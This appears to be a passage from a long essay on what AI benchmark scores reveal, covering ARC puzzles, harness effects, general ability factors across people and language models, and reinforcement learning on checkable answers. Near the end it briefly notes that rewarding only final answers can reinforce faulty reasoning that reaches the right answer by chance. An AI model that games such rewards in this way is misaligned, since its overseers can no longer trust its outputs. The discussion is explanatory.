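
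### Planetary orbits without a law of gravity

Another study by Vafa's group, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), comes closer to testing transfer. The researchers trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they gave it a little data on a related task, predicting the forces on planets, and examined how it extrapolated. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, but the formula that best described the network's predictions was nonsensical.

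It is possible to predict orbits without knowing the law behind them. Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them by gravity. Kepler's rules predict a planet's next position well, but they don't give the force between two arbitrary bodies. Accurate predictions of orbits are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything that would help it calculate forces.

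This test, like the one in the taxi dispute, relies on outputs, so the network might represent something like gravity without using it in the new task. But that would make little difference to anyone who wants to use the network to predict forces, unless they can find that representation and make the network use it.

### What an internal model predicts

A network that uses an accurate model of its task should handle new situations that follow the same rules. In the taxi experiments, the networks with poor maps failed almost every detour, while those with good maps completed most of them. An internal model can also help with other tasks that depend on the same facts. Vafa's group found that networks that did better on its extrapolation test also did better on such tasks after further training on them.

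The taxi network would probably need little retraining to estimate the distance between two intersections in Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues recovered the latitude and longitude of intersections almost exactly from its activations, though they didn't show that the network used these coordinates. Its map of Manhattan would be useless in Boston, where engineers could reuse the training method but would need routes from that city.

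A good internal model doesn't guarantee that a network will use it reliably. The two taxi networks trained on random routes had maps of similar quality, but the smaller one lost its place only a third as often and completed more detours. Leela's network can represent a winning line and still play a different move. To predict how often such failures will happen, researchers have to test the network on the kinds of situation it will face, even after they have found its internal model.

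## ARC puzzles: similar scores reached by different methods

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet introduced in 2019, tests systems on unfamiliar tasks by giving each of its 1,000 puzzles a different rule. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if every square is right. People see the squares as colours, but most AI systems receive each one as a digit from 0 to 9.

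A tiny puzzle of this kind might have only three squares in each grid:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | green, grey, light blue (3 5 8) | grey (5) |
| Second example | maroon, yellow, blue (9 4 1) | yellow (4) |
| Test | pink, red, orange (6 2 7) | ? |

Most people would answer red, because the rule seems to be "keep the middle square". A program that receives only digits could instead sort them by size and keep the middle one, a rule that also fits both examples. That rule gives 6, or pink. If the test row were 2 6 7, both rules would give 6, and a correct answer wouldn't show which one the program had used. With three different digits in random order, the two rules agree a third of the time.

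### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet built ARC around a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience. If one system needs three times as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill, and generalisation difficulty is the same, it gets a third of the credit. Chollet defines all three quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

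ARC follows the guide by giving few examples and relying only on knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet predicted that skill at ARC would transfer to other tasks, so that a program as good at ARC as people are would let anyone teach a computer a wide range of tasks by showing it a few examples.

An ARC score measures how well a system solves the puzzles, but not how much knowledge its builders put in or how many similar puzzles it trained on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), also points out that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

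### Four ways to solve the puzzles

Johan Wind won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with a program that contained no neural network. He wrote a library of grid operations by hand, such as cutting out a shape or filling in a hole. The program searched for sequences of these operations that turned every "before" grid in the examples into its "after" grid. Such a search can find only short rules, since 100 operations make 100 million four-step sequences. The program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

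In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, then selected among them by checking whether they fitted the examples. This method solved half of a set of public puzzles on which people average 64%. The model didn't have to be right often, because if only one program in 2,000 were correct, 8,000 attempts would include a correct one 98% of the time. But checking programs against the examples can't remove shortcuts that also fit them, such as a program that sorts the digits in the tiny puzzle above.

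A third approach is to train a network on the puzzles themselves. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, with only the final answers hidden, and the network learned a separate set of numbers to represent each puzzle. The best entry in the 2024 contest scored about 54% by giving a language model similar extra training at test time.

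The fourth approach uses reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on its low setting and 87.5% on its high setting, which used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public training puzzles.

The middle two approaches had similar scores, of about 44 to 54%, although the sets of puzzles differed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC methods, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost by a factor of more than 1,000. What an observer should expect from each system on other tasks also varies:

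| Approach | Other ARC puzzles it should solve (robustness) | Other tasks the same system can do (transfer) | What a new task must offer (method reuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through hand-written operations | Those with a short rule made of the same operations | None | A small set of useful operations, and examples to check against |
| Language model writing thousands of programs | Those whose rule the model can write at least occasionally | Many, especially in programming | A cheap way to check programs |
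| Small network trained on the puzzles | Similar ones, after more training | None | Hundreds of related puzzles |
| Reasoning model | Hard to predict without testing | Many | Answers that a computer can mark, for use in training |

The entries for transfer are based almost entirely on evidence other than the ARC scores. GPT-4o could already write essays and translate French before anyone tested it on ARC puzzles, and Wind's program still couldn't do either if it had solved every puzzle.

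It is easier to underrate how widely a method can be reused. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a modern program that searches for rules without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC from 2025, at $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, reports that the third-placed entry in that year's contest scored 12.6% on a private set and that the contest systems cost about $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger then reused their approach to recover differential equations from measurements in physics and biology. The puzzle program itself can't do this, but a search for the simplest rule that fits some data has many uses.

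ARC-AGI-2 was also the first hard test of how robust the reasoning models were. It has the same format as the original, now called ARC-AGI-1, and people still find it manageable, but o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. The released o3 wasn't identical to the expensive preview that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. That may explain part of the drop, but the drop is too big for it to be the main explanation. What o3 had learned from the first set of puzzles did not carry over to harder combinations of the same ideas.

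### Asking models for their rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it, so in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues also asked for the rule. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". When the set was new, people got 91% right, Wind's program 52% and GPT-4 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

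Beger and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw every puzzle as digits and, separately, as an image, and had to return a grid and a rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit. As a check, four of them independently sorted the same 192 rules, and any two agreed on about 85%. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose participants had seen images.

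One puzzle closely resembles the tiny one above. A participant wrote that the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. It fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which digits happened to stand for the colours. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule also fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer.

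The table gives the results with a medium amount of reasoning and the option of running Python code:

| | Correct grids, from digits | Correct grids, from images | Intended rules, from images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 19% |
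| People | Not tested | 73% | Not collected for wrong answers | 7% |

(The last column is for digits in the case of the models and images in the case of people. The 73% counts first attempts only.)

By the usual measure, o3 did slightly better than people. But when o3 and Gemini gave the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 73% of the time. The figure for people is usually given as about 90%, but about 19% of the rules behind their correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge, while the models almost always wrote a usable rule. Without those missing or unclear rules, 91% of people's rules were the intended ones. If we count them all as unintended, the figure is 74%, about the same as o3's. People who write "I just saw it" have often understood the puzzle, so the true figure is probably nearer 91%, but the gap between people and models is less certain than it looks.

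The comparison also can't separate the difference between people and models from the difference in format, because the models in this part were given digits and the people were given colours. Nobody can sort colours by size, so the people couldn't have used Claude's shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they were given digits. But they are criticising what researchers had inferred from models' high scores on this same digit format, and that criticism doesn't depend on what people would do.

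With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models found the intended rule, since all three stated it more often than they produced the right grid. Even if every correct grid came with an intended rule, Gemini failed to apply at least three-quarters of the intended rules it stated. The models often misjudged the size of the grid from the picture, and o3's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 29.2% when it could analyse the image with code. Gemini's main problem was probably reading the images, but someone who saw only its 5.8% accuracy would conclude that it hardly ever understood the puzzles.

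### Whether a stated rule is the rule the model used

All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the grid matched the stated rule, whether or not it was correct, so the models were probably not attaching plausible rules to unrelated answers. But a model could still have reached its answer by some other process and then stated a rule that fit it. People do this too, so the problem applies to both the human and the model results.

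Jenner's group could settle a similar question about chess by changing the activations inside Leela's network. Outside researchers can't do that with o3, Claude or Gemini, because the companies don't publish the networks, but they can change the puzzle. In the test row 2 6 7, keeping the middle square gives 6, and so does sorting the digits and keeping the middle one. If the red square (2) is replaced with a light blue one (8), the row becomes 8 6 7, and the first rule still gives 6 but the sorting rule gives 7. A model that states the sorting rule and answers 7 is very probably using it. This is Pfungst's method of supplying the cue on purpose, and it needs no access to the mechanism. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suggest that models do overfit to the standard digits.

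A model's rule can also change from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles, though the overall percentages hardly changed. A stated rule therefore describes one attempt, and the example above doesn't show that Claude generally solves middle-square puzzles by sorting.

I would also put less weight on how humanlike a rule sounds.

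Beger and colleagues found that people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. But one of o3's rules, which they counted as intended, was to return the middle element of a list. This rule mentions no object, yet it would work for any row of colours. The rules that count against robustness are those that depend on which digit stands for which colour, because they fail when the colours change.

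### From still puzzles to games

The three models in that study are now old, and scores have risen much higher since. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's results page listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Specialised systems improved almost as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 with a program that runs offline, and that three other teams passed 85%. This affects what GPT-6.2's score shows, because if a system built for these puzzles can get 91%, a score in the nineties is no longer much reason to suspect general ability in a system about which nothing else is known. Strong chess play likewise stopped being much reason to suspect general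 ability after Deep Blue.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with short games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the action count is a proxy for things such as data, time, computing and risk, and allows a direct comparison with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human standard for each level. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that standard.

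Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's formula than counting correct answers, because actions are a measure of experience. But the count covers only experience of the game being played, and leaves out the model's training, which may include thousands of similar games. It also leaves out thinking, so a system that has worked out how a game behaves can search through a million continuations, internally or in a program it has written, and then make ten moves, and only those moves count.

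The best score at launch was 0.51%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 7.78%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, but it ran with software that its developer had adapted for it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some evidence about how Astra played the games. In its notes, the model invented a compact shorthand for the objects in a game, what each control did and the moves it planned to make. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they finished a game, as brute-force systems do. But the strongest models tended either to fail or, once they understood the game, to play about as efficiently as people. That pattern would be surprising if Astra succeeded by trying actions at random.

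### Whether the harness is part of the system

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, software that passes it each new grid and carries out the action it chooses. ARC Prize uses two. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when a game gets long.

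| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 81.2% figure comes from Faisal's report on results of December 4 and is slightly above the 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The ranking of the models changes with the harness, with GPT-6.2 Astra first when the adapter is used and Claude Fable 5.2 first when it is not.

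For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than extra reasoning. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for judging a model and its harness together. The researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. Its score tripled when they let it keep its reasoning from earlier moves and condense its record. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. People who take the test remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning adds a difficulty that people don't face. A test meant to predict how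 the model will perform at work should also use the software it will have there.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness partly for fairness, so that every model plays under the same conditions. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes further and attributes the 99.9% to the harness.

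That headline can't be right as it stands. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help from OpenAI's two settings. Its official score on the public games was 13.33%, and three times that is 40%. Astra played different games, but the remaining gap is so large that most of it must come from the model. The harness made a big difference to Astra because Astra could use what the harness preserved.

A harness is part of the system if it is also used on the next task. The adapter keeps a record of reasoning, which is as useful for fixing software as for playing games, and OpenAI designed these features for general use, so a prediction about transfer should include them. A harness written for this kind of game is different. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got about 99% on the public games from Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without altering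 either model. Their software had the models write a program describing how each game worked, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. The software also reran games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

A good part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test is whether a system can work out that an unfamiliar game calls for experiments and a model of the rules, and here people had worked that out in advance. The result is strong evidence that their method can be reused wherever a task can be simulated in code, but weaker evidence that Opus 4.8 would handle an unfamiliar task alone. GPT-6 Astra needed less of this help, since it developed its shorthand with only a place to keep notes.

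### Low first scores and high later ones

Scores on the original ARC took about five years to pass 85%, but those on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 went from near zero to above 95% within two years. The low first scores on the newer versions are partly a result of how ARC Prize chooses its tasks, so they don't prove that the previous success was narrow. The foundation looks for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers discard whatever current models can do, the models will score badly on what remains, however general they are. A low score on tasks that nobody had selected in this way would be much stronger evidence of narrowness.

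The early score of 0.51% understated general ability, but the high later scores can overstate it. Once a format is public, developers can produce any number of similar puzzles for training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses "knowledge-dependent overfitting", in which a model does well on hidden puzzles because it knows the type. Hidden test games protect against memorised answers, but not against this kind of overfitting. The rise from 0.51% to 100% in eight months therefore probably exaggerates how much general ability improved.

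ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, since the games are small, predictable and have a definite end. Marcus agrees, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he calls the robustness of Astra's world models the key question. He was pleased to see a model building the kind of symbolic representation he had long argued for. But he says OpenAI has revealed so little about how Astra works that he is less confident about what it can and can't do.

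Users' reports offer some early evidence on transfer. ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, and GPT-6.2 Astra works out their goals as well as people do. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that the model has extreme difficulty telling what a user wants, and that most of the feedback he has seen is negative. This is one writer's summary of users' impressions, not a controlled test. The lack of feedback could explain the difference, since a game confirms a correct guess about its goal by moving on to the next level, while a user's request usually comes with no such signal.

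## Whether abilities go together in people, animals and language models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so one score is evidence about the rest. An employer who learns that a job applicant is quick at arithmetic can guess that the applicant also has a better vocabulary than most people, without knowing the mechanism behind either ability. This inference works only in populations where abilities go together.

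### Predicting one score from another

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two scores go together in a group. At 1, either score exactly predicts the other, and at 0 neither is any help. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on many different mental tests were all positively correlated. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50. This table uses invented but fairly typical figures:

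| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

Suppose that each test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, like an IQ test. The best guess at someone's vocabulary score is the average plus a fraction of their lead in arithmetic, and the fraction is the correlation. For a person who scores 130 in arithmetic, that gives

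100 + 0.50 × (130 − 100) = 115

The guess is rough, because actual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.50²) ≈ 13. About one such person in eight therefore has a below-average vocabulary, compared with half of the population.

Researchers often summarise such a table with a general factor. In its simplest form, this is the weighted average of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If n tests all have the same correlation r with each other, its share of the total variation is

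[1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

For 12 tests with a correlation of 0.47, that comes to 51%. Studies of people usually report 40 to 50%.

A large general factor therefore means only that the correlations are high, not that they have a single cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the rival explanations. Spearman proposed a "mental energy" that every test draws on. Godfrey Thomson argued that tests could be correlated because they use overlapping sets of small processes. If each test used a random half of 100 unrelated processes, any two tests would share about 25 of the 50 each used. Their correlation would be about 0.5, even though none of the processes was general. The guess of 115 is equally good under either explanation.

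Correlations between abilities describe how people differ, so they leave out whatever nearly everybody can do. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) notes that employers test for skills that vary between applicants and take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted. Much of what we infer from a person's success at multiplication depends on these shared abilities. For example, we can infer that the person can probably learn a card game, because nearly all adults can, whatever their multiplication score.

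### Chess skill and intelligence in people

Strong chess players don't score much higher than weak ones on intelligence tests, despite the game's reputation as a test of intelligence. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between chess skill and four broad abilities, including reasoning and short-term memory, was 0.24. Squaring this shows that about 6% of the variation in chess skill goes with each ability. A player whose chess skill is two standard deviations above the average in these studies should score only about 7 points higher than the average player on a reasoning test with an IQ-type scale.

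The correlation between chess skill and reasoning was 0.11 for adults, which cuts the 7 points to about 3. It was 0.32 for young players. Age may not explain the difference, because all the adults had official rankings and most of the young players didn't. Ranked players also varied less in skill than usual, which tends to lower a correlation, but the standard correction for this raises their correlation only from 0.14 to about 0.19.

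The correlation for full IQ tests was weaker still, at 0.10, and not statistically significant. But it came from only six samples, and one of them, a small elite group of young players, had a correlation of −0.51. Without that group, the average returns to 0.24.

In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, chess players averaged 120.5, about 20 points above the general public. Much stronger players scored about 7 points higher than the other players. One explanation for the players' lead over the public, which Burgoyne and colleagues take from an earlier review, is that people who score well on such tests are more attracted to chess. Starting young also seems to matter. In one study, players who began by the age of 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who began later.

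These figures don't refute Chollet's argument that a person who plays chess well must have a general ability to learn. Weak players have that ability too, so correlations among players hardly reflect it. But being a grandmaster is only slight evidence that someone is cleverer than other chess players.

### Individuals and species

Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in animals by giving many members of one species a set of tests. In their review *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found the results for rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but called for more evidence that the common factor was really intelligence. Ilić and Gignac also cite reports of a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer.

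A common factor in animals' scores could easily have another source. Most of the tests reward a correct choice with food, so an animal that is hungry, bold or quick to learn from reward might do better on all of them.

Comparing species is also difficult because the same test may measure different things in each. Finding hidden food might depend on memory in a monkey and on smell in a dog, and a task that requires picking things up favours species with hands. In *Where is the evidence for general intelligence in nonhuman animals?*, Huber (2017) replied to the review that rigorous tests suited to each species don't support the review's claims, either within species or between them. Huber also distrusts comparisons based on the number of published reports of clever behaviour. Species that are studied more tend to have more reports of every kind, so uncorrected counts partly reflect researchers'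 interest.

Even a well-established general factor in crows wouldn't settle the dispute about water and stones. It would mean that a crow good at the tube task would probably beat other crows at other tasks, but all of them might still be learning from reward.

### Language models as a population

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac had the largest sample, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a smaller one. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed models with scores on each of 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or tool use.

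| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

(Zhu counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two models.)

All these figures are higher than the usual 40 to 50% for people. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79. With that correlation, a model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark has about a 1 in 200 chance of being below average on another. For a person with an equally high arithmetic score, the chance of a below-average vocabulary was 1 in 8.

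The research group Epoch AI found that the type of benchmark made surprisingly little difference to how closely models' scores correlated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. This is part of the case for Epoch's index, which gives each model a single capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale so that researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

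Studies agree less about how many factors there are beyond the largest. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, and that up to three factors were detectable. Other studies have found one, two or eight. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is too small to count.

### Ability profiles

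High correlations don't mean that a model is equally good at everything. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70% on law questions, and 30, 20 and 10% on spatial puzzles. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model is far better at law. This is possible because the factor describes differences between models, not differences between one model's scores on different tasks. Language models could therefore have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have uneven abilities, although the ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who measure AI abilities, call it inconsistent to accept both.

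The group's other criticism is stronger. An ability that nearly all current models have, or that nearly all lack, produces no differences between them, so factor analysis can't detect it. As a result, the factors may change when new models arrive.

Their alternative is to measure what each question demands. In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding of other minds. A level of 0 usually means no demand, and 5 or more means a very high one. They then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. A model with ability 2 in logic will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however good it is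 at everything else.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained a simple program for each model to estimate from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. Accuracy here is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Basis for the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
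|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained to predict success from the question's text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Simple numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings lost the least accuracy on unfamiliar material, which suggests they measure something that matters across tasks. But the decline was greater for models that reason at length. Accuracy in predicting OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think a shortage of very hard questions made the strongest models harder to predict.

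A profile of this kind doesn't depend on which other models the researchers test, so it avoids the problem of an unstable population. But it needs a large and varied set of answers from the model itself, and it no longer starts from one narrow success.

### Relatives, size and release dates

The correlations across Ilić and Gignac's 591 models are less certain than they would be across 591 unrelated people. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, many of them near copies. To get the sample of 591, they treated two models of the same size as copies if their names were too similar. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results. But models with different names can still have the same ancestor, and most have trained on much the same web text.

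Shared text gives every model the same advantage, so it can't produce a correlation by itself. The models also have to differ in something that helps on most tests, and the obvious candidates are size and release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the general factor seems to be mostly a proxy for size. Zhu reports that adjusting those scores for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the human figure. In Zhu's own data, release date accounted for half the variation in the general factor. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

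It doesn't matter much for prediction whether the correlations come from size, since a bigger, newer model is likely to do better at most things. But someone who already knows a model's size and release date learns less from its score than the raw correlations suggest.

### Training for every test at once

A more serious possibility is that scores rise together because developers work on all the popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, which developers do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but they would predict success on a task no developer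 had prepared for only in the deep one.

Epoch's second-largest component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that rank high on it tend to do well on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models ranked high and several OpenAI models ranked low. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time, and suggests that the extra work on agents didn't fully carry over to mathematics.

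Zhu tested prediction more directly, by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the other eleven. For the four economic benchmarks, using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error by only 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1, and the advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. One general score therefore captures most of the predictive information in the other benchmarks. This doesn't settle Epoch's question, because Zhu hid the benchmarks only from the statistical analysis, and developers could still have trained their models for them.

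Epoch suggests trying an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring average performance across many tasks instead of looking for an underlying trait. They point out that users didn't always prefer the models with higher ARC scores. Measuring breadth directly is sensible when the tasks are known. For an unfamiliar task, someone still has to judge whether the measured tasks are similar enough to it, and an average alone helps little with that.

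### How mechanism decides the population

The choice of population matters even when two systems score similarly, as GPT-4o and the small network trained only on ARC puzzles did. Correlations among general-purpose language models are a reasonable guide to GPT-4o's other abilities, but they don't apply to the small network, just as correlations among people didn't apply to Deep Blue.

Even among people or among language models, correlations between abilities apply to a score only if it came about in much the same way as the scores used to calculate them. If a pupil has memorised the answers to a vocabulary test, the pupil's score no longer predicts anything about arithmetic. The same is true of a language model that has practised thousands of variants of one benchmark. It is also true of a model whose harness was written for one set of games, if the model is compared with others that had no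 such help.

An exceptionally high score can itself be a sign that they don't apply. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the systems somebody might encounter is a specialised mathematics program, and the rest are general-purpose models. On a hard test, 80% of the specialised programs get nearly full marks, compared with 4% of the general models. After a nearly perfect score, the odds that the system is specialised are

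1/19 × 0.80/0.04 ≈ 1.05

or about even. More mathematics problems of the same kind would only make the specialised program more likely, if it keeps doing better on them. A sentence about what the system trained on could settle the question, and so could asking it to summarise a letter.

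## Language-model agents in mathematics and research

A system may score nearly perfectly on a mathematics test because it practised on similar questions. That explanation is much weaker when a system solves an open problem, because there is no known answer to practise on. In 2026 language models solved hundreds of open problems. A mathematician who solves one can usually also plan a research project, explain the result to a student and drop an approach that isn't working. Whether the models' success suggests that they can do these things too depends on how developers trained them, how much they searched and how people checked the results.

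### Learning from answers that a computer can check

A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it to imitate the mathematics people have written, including their mistakes. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training makes rewarded outputs more likely.

In one common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, the model attempts each problem several times. Suppose that two attempts out of eight reach the right answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's credit is its own reward minus that average (DeepSeek also divides by the spread of the rewards):

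right attempt: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training makes the text of correct attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time, but they don't need to show it how to solve them.

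Rewarding only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, much as von Osten rewarded Hans with carrots for stopping at the right number. A proof checker such as Lean mostly prevents this. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

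Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what people intended. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Somebody still has to read the theorem's statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

### From AlphaProof to general-purpose models

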